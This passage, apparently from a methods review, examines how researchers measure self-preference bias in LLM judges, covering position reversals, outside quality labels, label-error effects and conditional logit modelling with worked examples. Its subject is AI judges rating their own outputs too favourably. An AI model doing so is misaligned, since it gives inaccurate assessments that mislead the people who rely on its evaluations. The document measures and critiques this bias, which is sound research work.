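When the winner changes with the order of the texts, giving each text half a point keeps a preference for a position from looking like a preference for an author. It also discards any real preference for an author in those pairs. Awuni and colleagues estimate that judges give their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support on average, with each reversed pair counted as zero. The estimate rose to 21.1 points when they used only pairs with the same winner in both orders.

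Removing dilution explains only part of the increase from 0.067 to 0.211, so 0.211 is not simply the undiluted effect. About 44.6% of pairs were consistent. If reversals had diluted the effect equally for every judge and family, removing them would give about 0.067 / 0.446 = 0.15. The rest of the increase comes from a change in the sample. Each judge family supplied a quarter of all the pairs, but Qwen supplied roughly 32% of the consistent ones and Gemma only 12%.

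Consistency also depends partly on the preference being studied. If its verdicts are independent, the judge with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20 picks its own text in both orders 18% of the time and the other text in both orders 8% of the time. Its own text therefore wins 18 out of 26 consistent pairs, or 69%, although its content preference corresponds to only 60%. Selecting the consistent pairs doubles the preference in log-odds. The same calculation cannot correct 0.211, because preferences vary from pair to pair and the two verdicts may not be independent. Awuni and colleagues present 0.211 only as a sensitivity check, and say that it is neither a corrected estimate nor a formal bound.

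Token probabilities preserve some of the information lost by discarding reversed verdicts. In the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its verdicts when the two texts swapped places, so discarding reversals would have left 11% of the pairs. They instead averaged the probabilities from both orders, which showed how strongly the judge favoured each text even when position decided the winner.

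### Refusals and unreadable answers

An author model may refuse the task or return a fragment, and the judge will then probably choose the other text for reasons unrelated to self-preference. Awuni and colleagues removed six of their 200 prompts because at least one response failed a length and quality check. Applying the check to every author's responses before judging is safer than removing odd pairs after seeing which text won. The check still changes the sample, because a model that often refuses difficult requests will be compared mainly on easy ones.

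The judge can also fail to give a readable verdict. In a second run by Awuni and colleagues, the software could read a verdict in 95.5% of 3,168 trials, leaving about 140 without one. If a judge picked its own text in half of the readable cases, its rate over all trials could be anywhere from 47.8% to 52.3%, depending on the missing verdicts. That range is small compared with a large bias, but it is wider than an effect of two or three percentage points.

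Missing verdicts cause bias when they depend on which text the judge was about to choose. Suppose a judge would choose its own text in half of 1,000 pairs, but writes longer explanations when it prefers the other text, and 10% of those explanations reach the output limit before the verdict. The researcher then has 500 verdicts for the judge's own text and 450 for the other, a self-selection rate of 52.6% even though the judge has no self-preference. Norman and colleagues turned off several models' built-in reasoning partly to prevent such cut-offs, and warn that their results may not hold when it is on. When reasoning stays on, a researcher can raise the output limit, repeat failed queries under a rule fixed in advance, and report the remaining failures separately for each author and order.

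## Measuring quality from outside the judge

Bias, the harmful rate and the equal-opportunity gap all depend on an outside label for each pair. Every label in the invented data was right. Real labels come from three sources, each of which relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

Researchers can use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and count the text with the correct answer as the better one. This assumes that correctness is the same as quality. For open-ended tasks, they can combine the votes of other models, which assumes that those models do not share the tested judge's preferences. They can also ask people, which assumes that one person's choice is close to what most people would choose.

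### Correct answers as labels

Chen and colleagues used a program to check answers to three sets of tasks. It compared each final answer with the known solution for the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500 and for 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. For the short Python exercises of MBPP+, it ran the code against tests. The 11 judges came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ranged in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

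The researchers then excluded every pair in which both answers were right or both were wrong. For the remaining pairs, they calculated each judge's harmful rate and its legitimate ratio (how often it was right when it chose its own text) against each of the seven opponents, and averaged the results. The table gives the figures for the Qwen2.5 judges, in percent.

| Judge size (parameters) | Picks own text, mathematics | Legitimate ratio, mathematics | Harmful rate, mathematics | Harmful rate, facts | Harmful rate, programming |
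|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.7 | 84.0 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| 7 billion | 35.5 | 93.5 | 56.9 | 63.6 | 47.7 |
| 14 billion | 31.9 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion | 51.3 | 97.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 |
| 72 billion | 55.2 | 97.3 | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

Larger judges pick their own solutions more often, and they are nearly always right to do so. But in the rare cases where the largest judge was wrong and its opponent was right, the judge usually picked its own solution. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that grows with ability.

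The 86.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It averages seven rates, five of them exactly 100% and two close to 50%. Against one opponent, Mistral-7B, the judge was correct in 98.8% of the pairs with one right answer. There were at most 500 such pairs, so it made at most six mistakes. It picked its own text every time that text was wrong, and each of those picks was a mistake, so the 100% rate for this opponent is based on at most six pairs. Six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

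Some of the published tables also conflict. In one, all of Qwen2.5-3B's choices of its own solution over Mistral-7B's were legitimate, but in another, its harmful rate against the same opponent was 71.4%. Both figures cannot be correct under the published definitions, so the calculations may have treated ties differently. The increase with size is clearest on the factual questions and does not hold everywhere. On mathematics, the harmful rate was nearly the same for the smallest Llama judge (32.7%) and the newer of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama judges (34.3%).

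Chen and colleagues also let the judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on mathematics fell from 56.9% to 19.3% on the same texts, so it could avoid many of its harmful verdicts by checking the solutions first. The 32-billion-parameter judge's rate fell less, from 71.0% to 56.2%. Neither result shows whether the remaining errors come from the judge favoring its own text or from its uncertainty about problems it could not solve.

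### What a correctness label leaves out

A correct final answer does not guarantee a good explanation. Suppose the judge's solution uses a sound method but has an error in the last line, while the opponent reaches the right number through a step that makes no sense. The label favours the opponent, but a teacher might give the judge's solution more marks. A model that guesses on a four-option question will also be right a quarter of the time. The prompt wording makes this problem worse, because judges of mathematics and factual answers were told to evaluate "the quality of their answers". Only judges of programming answers were asked specifically about accuracy and told to consider the tests.

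Excluding pairs in which both answers are correct can hide self-preference. Two correct solutions often differ only in style and clarity, so a judge's small preference for its own text would change the most verdicts there. A judge could favour its own style in all of these pairs and still have a harmful rate of zero.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, narrow the question until correctness is all there is to judge. One of their collections, IFEval, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The judge reads one text and decides whether it meets one requirement. The researchers take the requirements that a text fails and count how often the judge passes them anyway. They then compare the judge's leniency towards its own texts with its leniency towards texts from unrelated models:

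$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of failures passed in own texts}}{\text{share of failures passed in unrelated models' texts}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient to every model has a ratio of 1. On IFEval, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which is too wide to show a bias in either direction. On LiveCodeBench, where each requirement is that a program passes a certain test, GPT-5's ratio was 20.15 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78.

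A ratio of 20 does not mean that authorship made GPT-5 20 times as lenient. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and dividing by a very small number easily gives a large ratio. A model that misunderstands a task may also write faulty code and then approve it for the same reason. The interval of 16.57 to 24.58 is probably too narrow, because Pombal and colleagues treated the 5,685 tests as independent. The tests belong to only 177 problems, and code that fails one test for a problem often fails others.

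In a further experiment on IFEval, using only open models, the same researchers found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two texts than when they checked requirements one at a time. They suggest that a judge may recognise its own text more easily next to another model's.

### Votes of other models

*Beyond the Surface* deals with tasks that mostly have no single right answer. It uses 500 examples each from a set of general instructions, a German–English translation set and a test of truthfulness. The true win rate in its DBG score comes from three "gold judges": GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each gold judge compares the two texts in both orders, and the text with more support wins. The tested judges come from other model families, so no gold judge rates its own text.

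On the general instructions, larger judges were less biased. The researchers paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The 0.5B model picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the gold judges did, while the 14B model did so only 2.1 points more often. This is consistent with the harmful rates that Chen and colleagues found, because a strong judge writes few inferior answers and so has few chances to prefer one wrongly.

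The smallest judge's score may not reflect self-preference. Choosing at random would give the same 41.7 points if the gold judges preferred the small model's answers in 8.3% of pairs, which is plausible because its opponent has 140 times as many parameters. Among three judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training for reasoning made no consistent difference. The ordinary version scored 2.6 points and the two reasoning versions scored 0.6 and 4.8, but 500 examples are probably too few to distinguish scores this close.

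The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku needs a different caution, because the researchers discarded the pairs in which it reversed its verdict when the texts were swapped, more than 45% of the total. Haiku picked its own answer in 96.6% of the rest, while the gold judges' rate was 88.0%. Discarding reversals exaggerates a preference. If an unbiased judge picked its own text 88% of the time in each order, and its two verdicts were independent, it would pick its own text in 98% of the consistent pairs. The paper concludes only that Haiku "may exhibit" self-preference, but these two rates don't support even that.

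Gold judges have tastes of their own, which change the paper's approximation for a small authorship bonus. If the tested judge's bonus for its own text is b and the gold judges' average bonus for the same text is g, then

$$\text{DBG}\approx p(1-p)\,(b-g)$$

where p is again the chance that an unbiased judge would pick the text. The score therefore measures how much more the tested judge favours the text than the gold judges do. Suppose the texts are equally good, b is 0.59 and g is 0.30. The judge picks its own text 64% of the time and the gold judges pick it 57% of the time, so the score is 7 points, half the true bias of 14. If the gold judges liked the style as much as the tested judge does, the score would be zero. If they disliked it, the score would be too high.

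The researchers assume that the gold judges' bonuses are small or cancel out, but one of their experiments gives reason to doubt this. After they trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations, the models scored 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' versions. The shared training data may have given the models similar preferences, although it may also have made their answers more alike. Commercial models' training data also overlaps, and Google makes both the tested Gemma and the gold judge Gemini.

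To validate the gold judges, the researchers had people compare answers from two Llama models to 100 instructions. People preferred the larger model's answers in 63% of cases, and the gold judges did in 66%. But people and the gold judges agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, compared with the 54% expected by chance given these totals. The totals are close because disagreements in opposite directions cancel, which reduces error in the DBG score but not in a harmful rate calculated from the same labels.

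Outside judges can also be biased towards themselves. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the outside label for an answer is its average rank from seven other models, and each of those seven may move its own answer up, which pushes the remaining answers down. If every judge moves its own answer up by s places, the others drop by s/7 on average, and the measured difference is

$$s+\frac{s}{7}=\frac{8}{7}s$$

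The published average of 1.22 places would then correspond to a real shift of 1.07. This error is small because there are seven outside judges. With two, it would add half of the real shift, s, to the average.

Pombal and colleagues point out the opposite error in their own work on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. Their label is a majority vote of five judges, one from each tested family, so the panel always includes the tested judge or another model from its family. This pulls the label towards the tested judge's verdict and makes its bias look smaller than it is. GPT-5 still scored its own answers about 4 points higher than the panel did.

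### Pairs that two models score as equal

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* uses model scores to choose pairs of equally good answers rather than to pick a winner in each pair. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 2,000 answers that 20 models gave to 100 questions, scoring relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers averaged the scores and counted two answers to the same question as equally good if their averages differed by no more than 0.25. The judge under test then compared its own answer with the equally good ones, and the researchers subtracted the baseline measured on other models' texts.

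This method needs no human labels, which the researchers estimate would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. The scoring cost $77.81. They also test whether each judge can recognise a large difference in quality, by giving it 100 pairs of texts whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the 20 judges picked the better text in fewer than 80 of these pairs, so their bias scores mean little.

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229. Claude's score may be negative because it is too critical of its own answers, or because the two scorers rate its answers too highly, in which case the rival answers they scored as equal are really better.

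The threshold is also finer than the scores allow. The two scorers disagreed about the same answer by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the limit for calling two different answers equal. If this noise were random, it might seem to cancel over many pairs, but it does not cancel when one model is generally better than the other. Suppose one model's answers average 9.0 and another's 8.0, and 80% of the variation in each model's scores is real. (The correlation of 0.66 between the scorers implies about this reliability for their average.) When an answer from each model scores 8.5, the best estimates of their true quality are

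$$9.0+0.8(8.5-9.0)=8.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8.0+0.8(8.5-8.0)=8.4$$

The stronger model's answer probably scored lower than it deserved, and the weaker model's higher. An unbiased judge from the stronger model would then pick its own answer more often than not, and would appear to favour itself. This cannot be the main cause of the published differences, because the researchers found no clear linear relation between a model's average score and its bias. It could still affect the bias measured for an individual judge.

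To check the pairs, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by perceived quality, and their groups matched the score-based classification in 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose difficult cases near the threshold for this test. The main conclusions also held when they varied the threshold from 0 to 0.75.

### Human choices

Human labels avoid the problem of models having shared preferences, which is why Wataoka and colleagues used people's votes and the résumé-screening study used human annotators. But people also disagree. Zheng and colleagues reported 81% agreement between humans, which gives a rough error rate. If every pair has a true winner and each person independently misses it with probability e, two people disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 0.19 gives e ≈ 0.11, so a single person's vote would be wrong in about one pair in nine. When two texts are nearly equal in quality,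 there may be no true winner, and the vote then mostly reflects personal taste.

People may also consistently undervalue some feature of a model's texts. Any accurate judge would then seem biased towards that model. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, corrects for this with six control judges. The researchers measure how much more often the tested judge prefers a model's texts than people do, then subtract the same excess for the controls. Let J be the judge's rate of preferring those texts, K the controls' average rate and H the human rate. If all of them saw the same comparisons, the result is

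$$(J-H)-(K-H)=J-K$$

The human rate cancels, which removes any error in the human labels. But the correction then replaces human judgement with the votes of other models, whose preferences may not be neutral either.

### How wrong labels look like harmful self-preference

A hypothetical perfect judge always picks the better text, whoever wrote it. Its own text is better in 800 of 1,000 pairs. The labels are wrong in a random 10% of pairs, a slightly lower error rate than that of the single human votes above.

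| | Judge picks its own text | Judge picks the rival's text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label favours own text | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Label favours the rival's text | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In 80 of the 800 pairs where the judge's text is better, the label wrongly favours the rival. The judge correctly picks its own text in these pairs, but the researcher counts all 80 verdicts as harmful. The measured harmful rate is 80/260, or 31%, although the true rate is zero. The label errors also distort the other measures, giving a bias of 6 percentage points and an equal-opportunity gap of 28.

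If w is the share of pairs in which the judge's text is really better and e is the share of wrong labels, the false harmful rate is

$$\frac{e\,w}{e\,w+(1-e)(1-w)}$$

| Judge's text really better in | 2% of labels wrong | 10% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% of pairs | 7.5% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% of pairs | 28% | 68% | 83% |

The false rate rises with the judge's ability, because a strong judge has few real losses and many wins that a wrong label can turn into apparent losses. Chen and colleagues' harmful rates rise with ability too. Their labels should be much more accurate than human votes, but a grading program can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. When the judge was wrong and its opponent right in only six pairs, a few such mistakes would be enough to change the result.

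A researcher who knows the error rate can correct for it. If S is the number of times the judge picks its own text and H is now the number of those choices that the labels count as harmful, the estimated number of truly harmful choices is

$$\frac{H-eS}{1-2e}$$

In the example, this gives (80 − 0.1 × 800)/0.8 = 0, the correct value. For the GPT-4 counts that Wataoka and colleagues published, random errors in only 8% of the human votes would account for all 160 apparently harmful verdicts. The real error rate is unknown and the errors may not be random, so GPT-4 may still have been biased.

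Collecting more votes per pair makes the label more accurate. If three people vote independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong in 2.8% of pairs, and the false harmful rate in the example drops from 31% to 10%. Three models with similar preferences would improve the label less, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Recent frontier judges

Most of the judges in these experiments are old by 2026 standards. The newest results come from *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, whose eight judges include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 620 questions from practising physicians, the judges gave their own texts an average advantage of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The advantage fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places in simulated conversations with patients. The judges ranked eight texts at once, so these figures can't be converted directly into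 a rate for pairs.

*GAUGE* (2026) compares two judges' ratings of AI agents, models that carry out tasks step by step. Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference between the two judges' ratings was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. With only two judges, this could mean that Opus favours Claude agents or that GPT-5.5 undervalues them. After correcting with control judges, *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-5 favoured texts from the related GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points and that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured texts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6. Both results concern text from related models, not the judge's own text.

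*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) has the most reliable labels of the recent studies, because a program checks whether an agent called the right software tools. GPT-5.4 showed no overall self-preference, but on one measure, the accuracy of the sequence of calls, it overrated its own agents by 0.172 and any other model's agents by at most 0.008. The researchers describe this as a possible effect that their design cannot confirm. Their control judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not treat GPT-5.4's work unusually, but OpenAI makes both models, so the control is not fully independent.

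None of these judges is among the frontier models released in September 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evidence of self-preference comes from other models' judgments and has not been confirmed with checked answers or human choices.

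## Fitting a conditional logit to the choices

An outside label sorts pairs into those the judge's own text should win and those it should lose. Researchers usually also measure other differences between the two texts, such as length and position, and want to know how much authorship matters when all of these are equal. They typically estimate this with a conditional logit, a regression for choices within a set, which here is a pair of texts.

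### From two scores to a probability

Let x₁ and x₂ be lists of measured features of the two texts, and let β be a list of weights, one for each feature. Multiplying the features by their weights and adding up the results gives each text a score, x₁β or x₂β. Each text also gets a random part, ε, which stands for everything the features leave out. The judge picks the text with the higher total, so it picks text 1 if

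$$x_1\beta+\varepsilon_1>x_2\beta+\varepsilon_2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1<(x_1-x_2)\beta$$

Turning this condition into a probability requires an assumption about the random parts. If they are independent and both follow the same extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then their difference follows the logistic distribution, as lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL show. In its standard form, a logistic variable falls below v with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which gives

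$$P(\text{choose 1})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(x_1-x_2)\beta\right)}$$

The log-odds of choosing text 1 are (x₁ − x₂)β, so each measured difference adds its own amount to the log-odds. If a text gains 0.3 for being 100 words longer and 0.5 for coming first, its log-odds are 0.8 and its chance of being chosen is 69%.

The economist Daniel McFadden developed conditional logit and described it in a 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. McFadden (1976) recalls in the survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* that a problem about the choice of highway routes prompted the work. His research later helped to predict how many people would use public transport, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Daniel L. McFadden*.

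The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 gives each competitor a positive strength s and sets the chance that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 at s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Replacing each strength with e^(xβ) produces the conditional logit formula. Elo ratings use the same formula on a scale where one unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, derives the conditional logit differently, from the axioms of the psychologist Duncan Luce. The key axiom is that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. McFadden's survey explains why this can fail. If people are indifferent between a bicycle and a pony, adding a second bicycle in another colour should leave the pony with half the choices, but the model predicts a third. This problem cannot arise when a judge compares only two texts, but it could affect a study in which a judge picks the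 best of several texts and two of them are nearly identical.

The random part is needed even when the judge runs at temperature 0 and nearly always repeats its verdicts, because the unmeasured features of the texts still vary from pair to pair. McFadden makes a similar point about people, that the same formula describes one person whose tastes vary at random and a population of people with fixed but different tastes.

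### What cancels and what does not

Only the difference x₁ − x₂ enters the formula, so anything that adds the same amount to both scores drops out. The main advantage of working within pairs is that the researcher does not have to measure the question's difficulty, the topic or the judge's general leniency, provided each affects both scores equally.

Conditioning on each résumé pair absorbs what the two résumés share, such as the candidate's career, but not differences between them, including differences in quality. Xu and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that it absorbs "all pair-specific quality differences". If the model wrote the clearer summary, that advantage stays in the comparison unless a control variable, a measured feature that stands in for quality, captures it. Xu and colleagues add such controls, so their estimate depends on how well those controls measure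 quality.

### The self indicator is the constant

Researchers represent authorship with a self indicator, which equals 1 for the text the judge wrote and 0 for the other. If the judge's own text is always listed as text 1, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 in every pair. A variable with the same value in every row is a constant term, or intercept. With one judge, the model is therefore an ordinary logistic regression:

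$$\text{log-odds(judge picks own text)}=\beta+\gamma_1 d_1+\gamma_2 d_2+\dots$$

From here on, β is the coefficient of the self indicator alone. Each d is a control's value for the judge's text minus its value for the rival's, and each γ is that control's weight.

The constant is the log-odds that the judge picks its own text when every measured difference is zero. Those log-odds include self-preference, but also any average quality advantage that the judge's texts still have when the controls show no difference:

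$$\beta=\text{self-preference}+\text{quality gap the controls miss}$$

A constant of 1.27 could mean a self-preference of 1.27 with perfect controls, or no self-preference with controls that miss a quality gap equivalent to 1.27. Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more pairs can't distinguish them.

Adding more rivals does not solve the problem either. Stata's documentation on McFadden's model explains that only relative differences matter, so a model with A options can have only A − 1 intercepts. If a judge compares its own text with texts from seven other models, the regression can estimate seven differences. Each contains the same sum of the judge's writing ability and its self-preference. Raising the ability term by 0.5 and lowering the self-preference term by 0.5 changes none of the predictions.

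The following pseudocode fits the model for one judge:

```
for each verdict i:
    y[i]     = 1 if the judge picked its own text, else 0
    first[i] = +1 if its own text came first, else -1
    for each control k:
        d[i,k] = k(own text) - k(rival text)   # do not subtract the mean

fit a logistic regression of y on: constant, first, d
compute standard errors clustered by prompt

beta = the constant
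gap  = (exp(beta) - 1) / (exp(beta) + 1)
```

The order variable separates the effect of position from that of authorship. If there are no other controls and the judge sees every pair in both orders, the constant is the average of the log-odds for the two orders. Zhang and colleagues define this average as the content preference.

Some researchers list the texts by position instead and model the log-odds of picking the first text. The constant is then the judge's preference for the first position, and the self indicator becomes a variable equal to 1 if the judge's own text comes first and −1 if it comes second. The two layouts give identical estimates, but a reader who confuses them will mistake a position effect for self-preference.

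The warning about the mean matters because many programs automatically standardise variables by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing is harmless, but subtracting the mean turns the constant into the log-odds for a pair with average differences. If the judge usually writes the better text, the estimate of self-preference then includes its typical advantage again.

Another common layout gives each text its own row, without taking differences. Awuni and colleagues used this layout to estimate a same-family coefficient of 0.270. In pairs with a text from the judge's own family, that text received 55.1% of the support on average, which would give a coefficient of ln(0.551/0.449) = 0.20 in a conditional logit. The published coefficient is higher because the layout compares these texts with all the other rows, which average 48.3%. Those rows include the competing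 texts that lost support to the family texts, so the estimate counts part of the advantage twice.

### The 1,000 pairs with and without a control

Without controls, β for the invented dataset is the log-odds of the judge's 73% self-selection rate, or 0.99. The standard error is 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.13.

Now add the outside label as a control. Each better text gets a 1 and each worse text a 0, so the difference d is +1 in the 600 pairs where the judge's text is better and −1 in the other 400. The judge picks its own text in 570 of the 600 and in 160 of the 400, so the fitted log-odds are

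$$\beta+\gamma=\ln\frac{570}{30}=2.94,\qquad \beta-\gamma=\ln\frac{160}{240}=-0.41$$

Solving these gives γ = 1.67 and β = 1.27, with a standard error of 0.11. This β corresponds to the 78% chance, mentioned earlier, that the judge picks its own text over an equally good one.

None of the 1,000 pairs contains two equally good texts. The 78% is an interpolation between pairs with d = +1 and pairs with d = −1, so it depends on the shape of the curve that joins them. McFadden's survey lists several curves that researchers have used in place of the logistic. The estimate at equal quality would be 76% with the normal curve, 67.5% with a straight line, and 90% with the arctangent curve. All four curves, including the logistic, reproduce the observed counts exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one.

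The interpolation also assumes that the judge's text leads in quality by as much when it is better as it trails when it is worse. This can fail even if every label is correct, because the labels record only which text is better, not by how much. For example, a judge with no self-preference could have log-odds equal to the quality gap. If its own text leads by 3 units whenever it is better and trails by 2 whenever it is worse, it picks its own text in 95% and 12% of those pairs, respectively. The regression would estimate β as (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, wrongly implying that the judge would pick its own text 62% of the time at equal quality. The whole estimate comes from the difference between the two margins.

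Including pairs that are actually close in quality would reduce both problems. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* uses only such pairs, although the scores that identify them are noisy. A finer quality measure, such as the share of a group of human readers who prefer the text, would also help because the regression could use pairs with small quality gaps in either direction.

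### Why the coefficient can rise

In the invented data, controlling for quality raises the judge's self-preference coefficient from 0.99 to 1.27, although it would be expected to lower it because the judge usually writes the better text. The increase is due to non-collapsibility, which means that in a logistic model the coefficient for a whole group can differ from the coefficient within its subgroups even without confounding.

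This is clearest in a balanced version of the data, where the judge's text is better in exactly half of the pairs, so neither author has an overall advantage, and the judge's rates are still 95% and 40%. The judge then picks its own text in 67.5% of all pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.73 without the control. With the control, β is still 1.27. The two estimates differ by 0.54 even though quality could not have confounded the first.

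The difference arises because the logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100%. Starting from 78%, adding 1.67 to the log-odds raises the chance of picking the judge's own text by 17 percentage points, to 95%. Subtracting 1.67 lowers it by 38 points, to 40%. Averaging over the two kinds of pairs therefore pulls the overall rate towards 50% and β towards zero. Adding a control that explains many of the choices removes this averaging, so β moves away from zero.

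In the original dataset, the judge's text is better in 60% of pairs. Holding quality at its average level raises the log-odds from 0.99 to 1.60, and removing the judge's average advantage then lowers them to 1.27. A program that automatically subtracted the mean would skip the second step and report 1.60 as the constant.

A coefficient that stays the same or rises when controls are added is therefore weak evidence that quality did not matter. Awuni and colleagues report a same-family coefficient that rose from 0.270 to 0.301 as they added controls for quality, style, length and other features. On a smaller set of pairs with human labels, it rose from 0.370 to 0.382 when they added the label. They warn that non-collapsibility can change coefficients between models with different controls. They give this warning about a coefficient that fell, but it applies equally to one that rises.

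Probabilities are easier to compare across models than coefficients. In the invented data, setting β to zero in the model without controls lowers the predicted self-selection rate by 23 percentage points, from 73% to 50%. In the model with the quality label, setting β to zero while keeping each pair's label lowers the rate by 16 points, from 73% to 57%. Controlling for quality reduces the estimated effect of authorship on this rate by almost a third, even though the coefficient rises.

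In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) use this kind of model to study how citations affect choices between scientific answers. They report effects as predicted changes in probability, averaged over the pairs. Raising the difference in citation diversity by one standard deviation increased an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with human readers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with four LLM judges.

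### Converting a coefficient into a gap

At equal quality, the judge picks its own text with probability e^β/(1 + e^β) and the rival's with probability 1/(1 + e^β). The difference is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{\beta}+1}$$

For β = 1.27, the formula gives the gap of 0.56 reported earlier, and applying it to both ends of the 95% interval for β gives a range of 0.49 to 0.63. For small coefficients the gap is about β/2, so a β of 0.10 means a gap of about 5 percentage points.

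Without controls, the formula gives the parity gap of 0.46. With controls, the gap describes a hypothetical pair in which every measured difference is zero. It doesn't measure the share of verdicts that self-preference changed. In the invented data, the gap with controls is 56 points, while self-preference changed 16% of verdicts.

### Standard errors and sample size

A pair tells the researcher most about β when the judge could easily have chosen either text. In the model without controls, the standard error is one over the square root of the total information, where each pair contributes p(1 − p) and p is the fitted chance that the judge picks its own text. This contribution cannot exceed 0.25, so for n pairs

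$$\text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}\geq\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Adding controls cannot bring the standard error below this limit, because estimating their weights uses some of the same information. For 1,000 pairs, the limit is 0.063. In the example, the standard error is 0.071 without the quality label and 0.107 with it.

The limit of 2/√n on the standard error helps in planning how many pairs to collect. At the usual 5% significance level, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting β equal to 2.8 × 2/√n and solving for n gives a minimum of about 31/β² pairs.

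| Chance of picking own text at equal quality | β | Gap | Minimum number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 190 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 80 |

These figures are for the best case, with independent pairs and no controls. In the invented data, the quality label and the uneven choices make the variance 2.8 times its minimum, so a study with similar data would need nearly three times as many pairs. A pilot of a few hundred pairs can give a better estimate of this factor.

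### Several pairs from one prompt

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, but the formula treats them as if they were. Clustering the standard errors by prompt allows for this. The software takes the difference between the actual choice (1 or 0) and the fitted probability for each pair, then sums these differences within each prompt before squaring, so errors in the same direction accumulate.

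If the 1,000 pairs came from 200 prompts with five rivals each, and verdicts on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The standard error without controls would rise from 0.071 to 0.106. If all five verdicts on each prompt always matched, it would be 0.159, the same as for 200 independent pairs. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are only a few dozen prompts, so a study gains more from new prompts than from new rivals.

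The right level for clustering standard errors depends on the design. Xu and colleagues clustered by résumé pair, which is enough for their data because each regression uses every original résumé only once. Awuni and colleagues had six pairs per prompt and four judges, so they clustered by prompt. This gave them 194 clusters for 4,656 observations. Their regressions also contain each observation twice, once for each text in the pair. Without clustering, the copies would have counted as new data and made the standard errors about 30% too small.

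### Ties and half points

A conditional logit needs a winner in every pair. Hou and colleagues dropped ties, while Awuni and colleagues counted them as half a win and fitted a fractional logit, which accepts outcomes between 0 and 1. After they combined the two orders of each pair, 62.3% of their observations were fractional.

The treatment of reversals changes the coefficient. The judge in the earlier example picks its own text in both orders in 300 pairs, picks the other in both orders in 200, and reverses in 500. Dropping the reversals gives β = 0.41, and counting them as half points gives 0.20. The correct standard errors are 0.091 and 0.045, so both estimates are about four and a half standard errors from zero. The two methods give equally strong evidence of a preference but different estimates of its size, so papers that treat reversals differently can't be compared by their coefficients.

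Half points also affect the standard error, because the usual formula assumes that every outcome is 0 or 1. For the half-point estimate, it would give 0.064 instead of 0.045. A robust standard error corrects this by using the actual spread of the outcomes, and it can legitimately fall below 2/√n. If every verdict is a forced choice, a standard error well below 2/√n needs an explanation, such as duplicated rows.

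### Judges that almost always pick one side

If a judge picks its own text in all 1,000 pairs, no finite coefficient β fits best, because a larger β always makes those choices more probable. This is called separation. Some programs report an error, while others stop after a fixed number of steps and print a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error.

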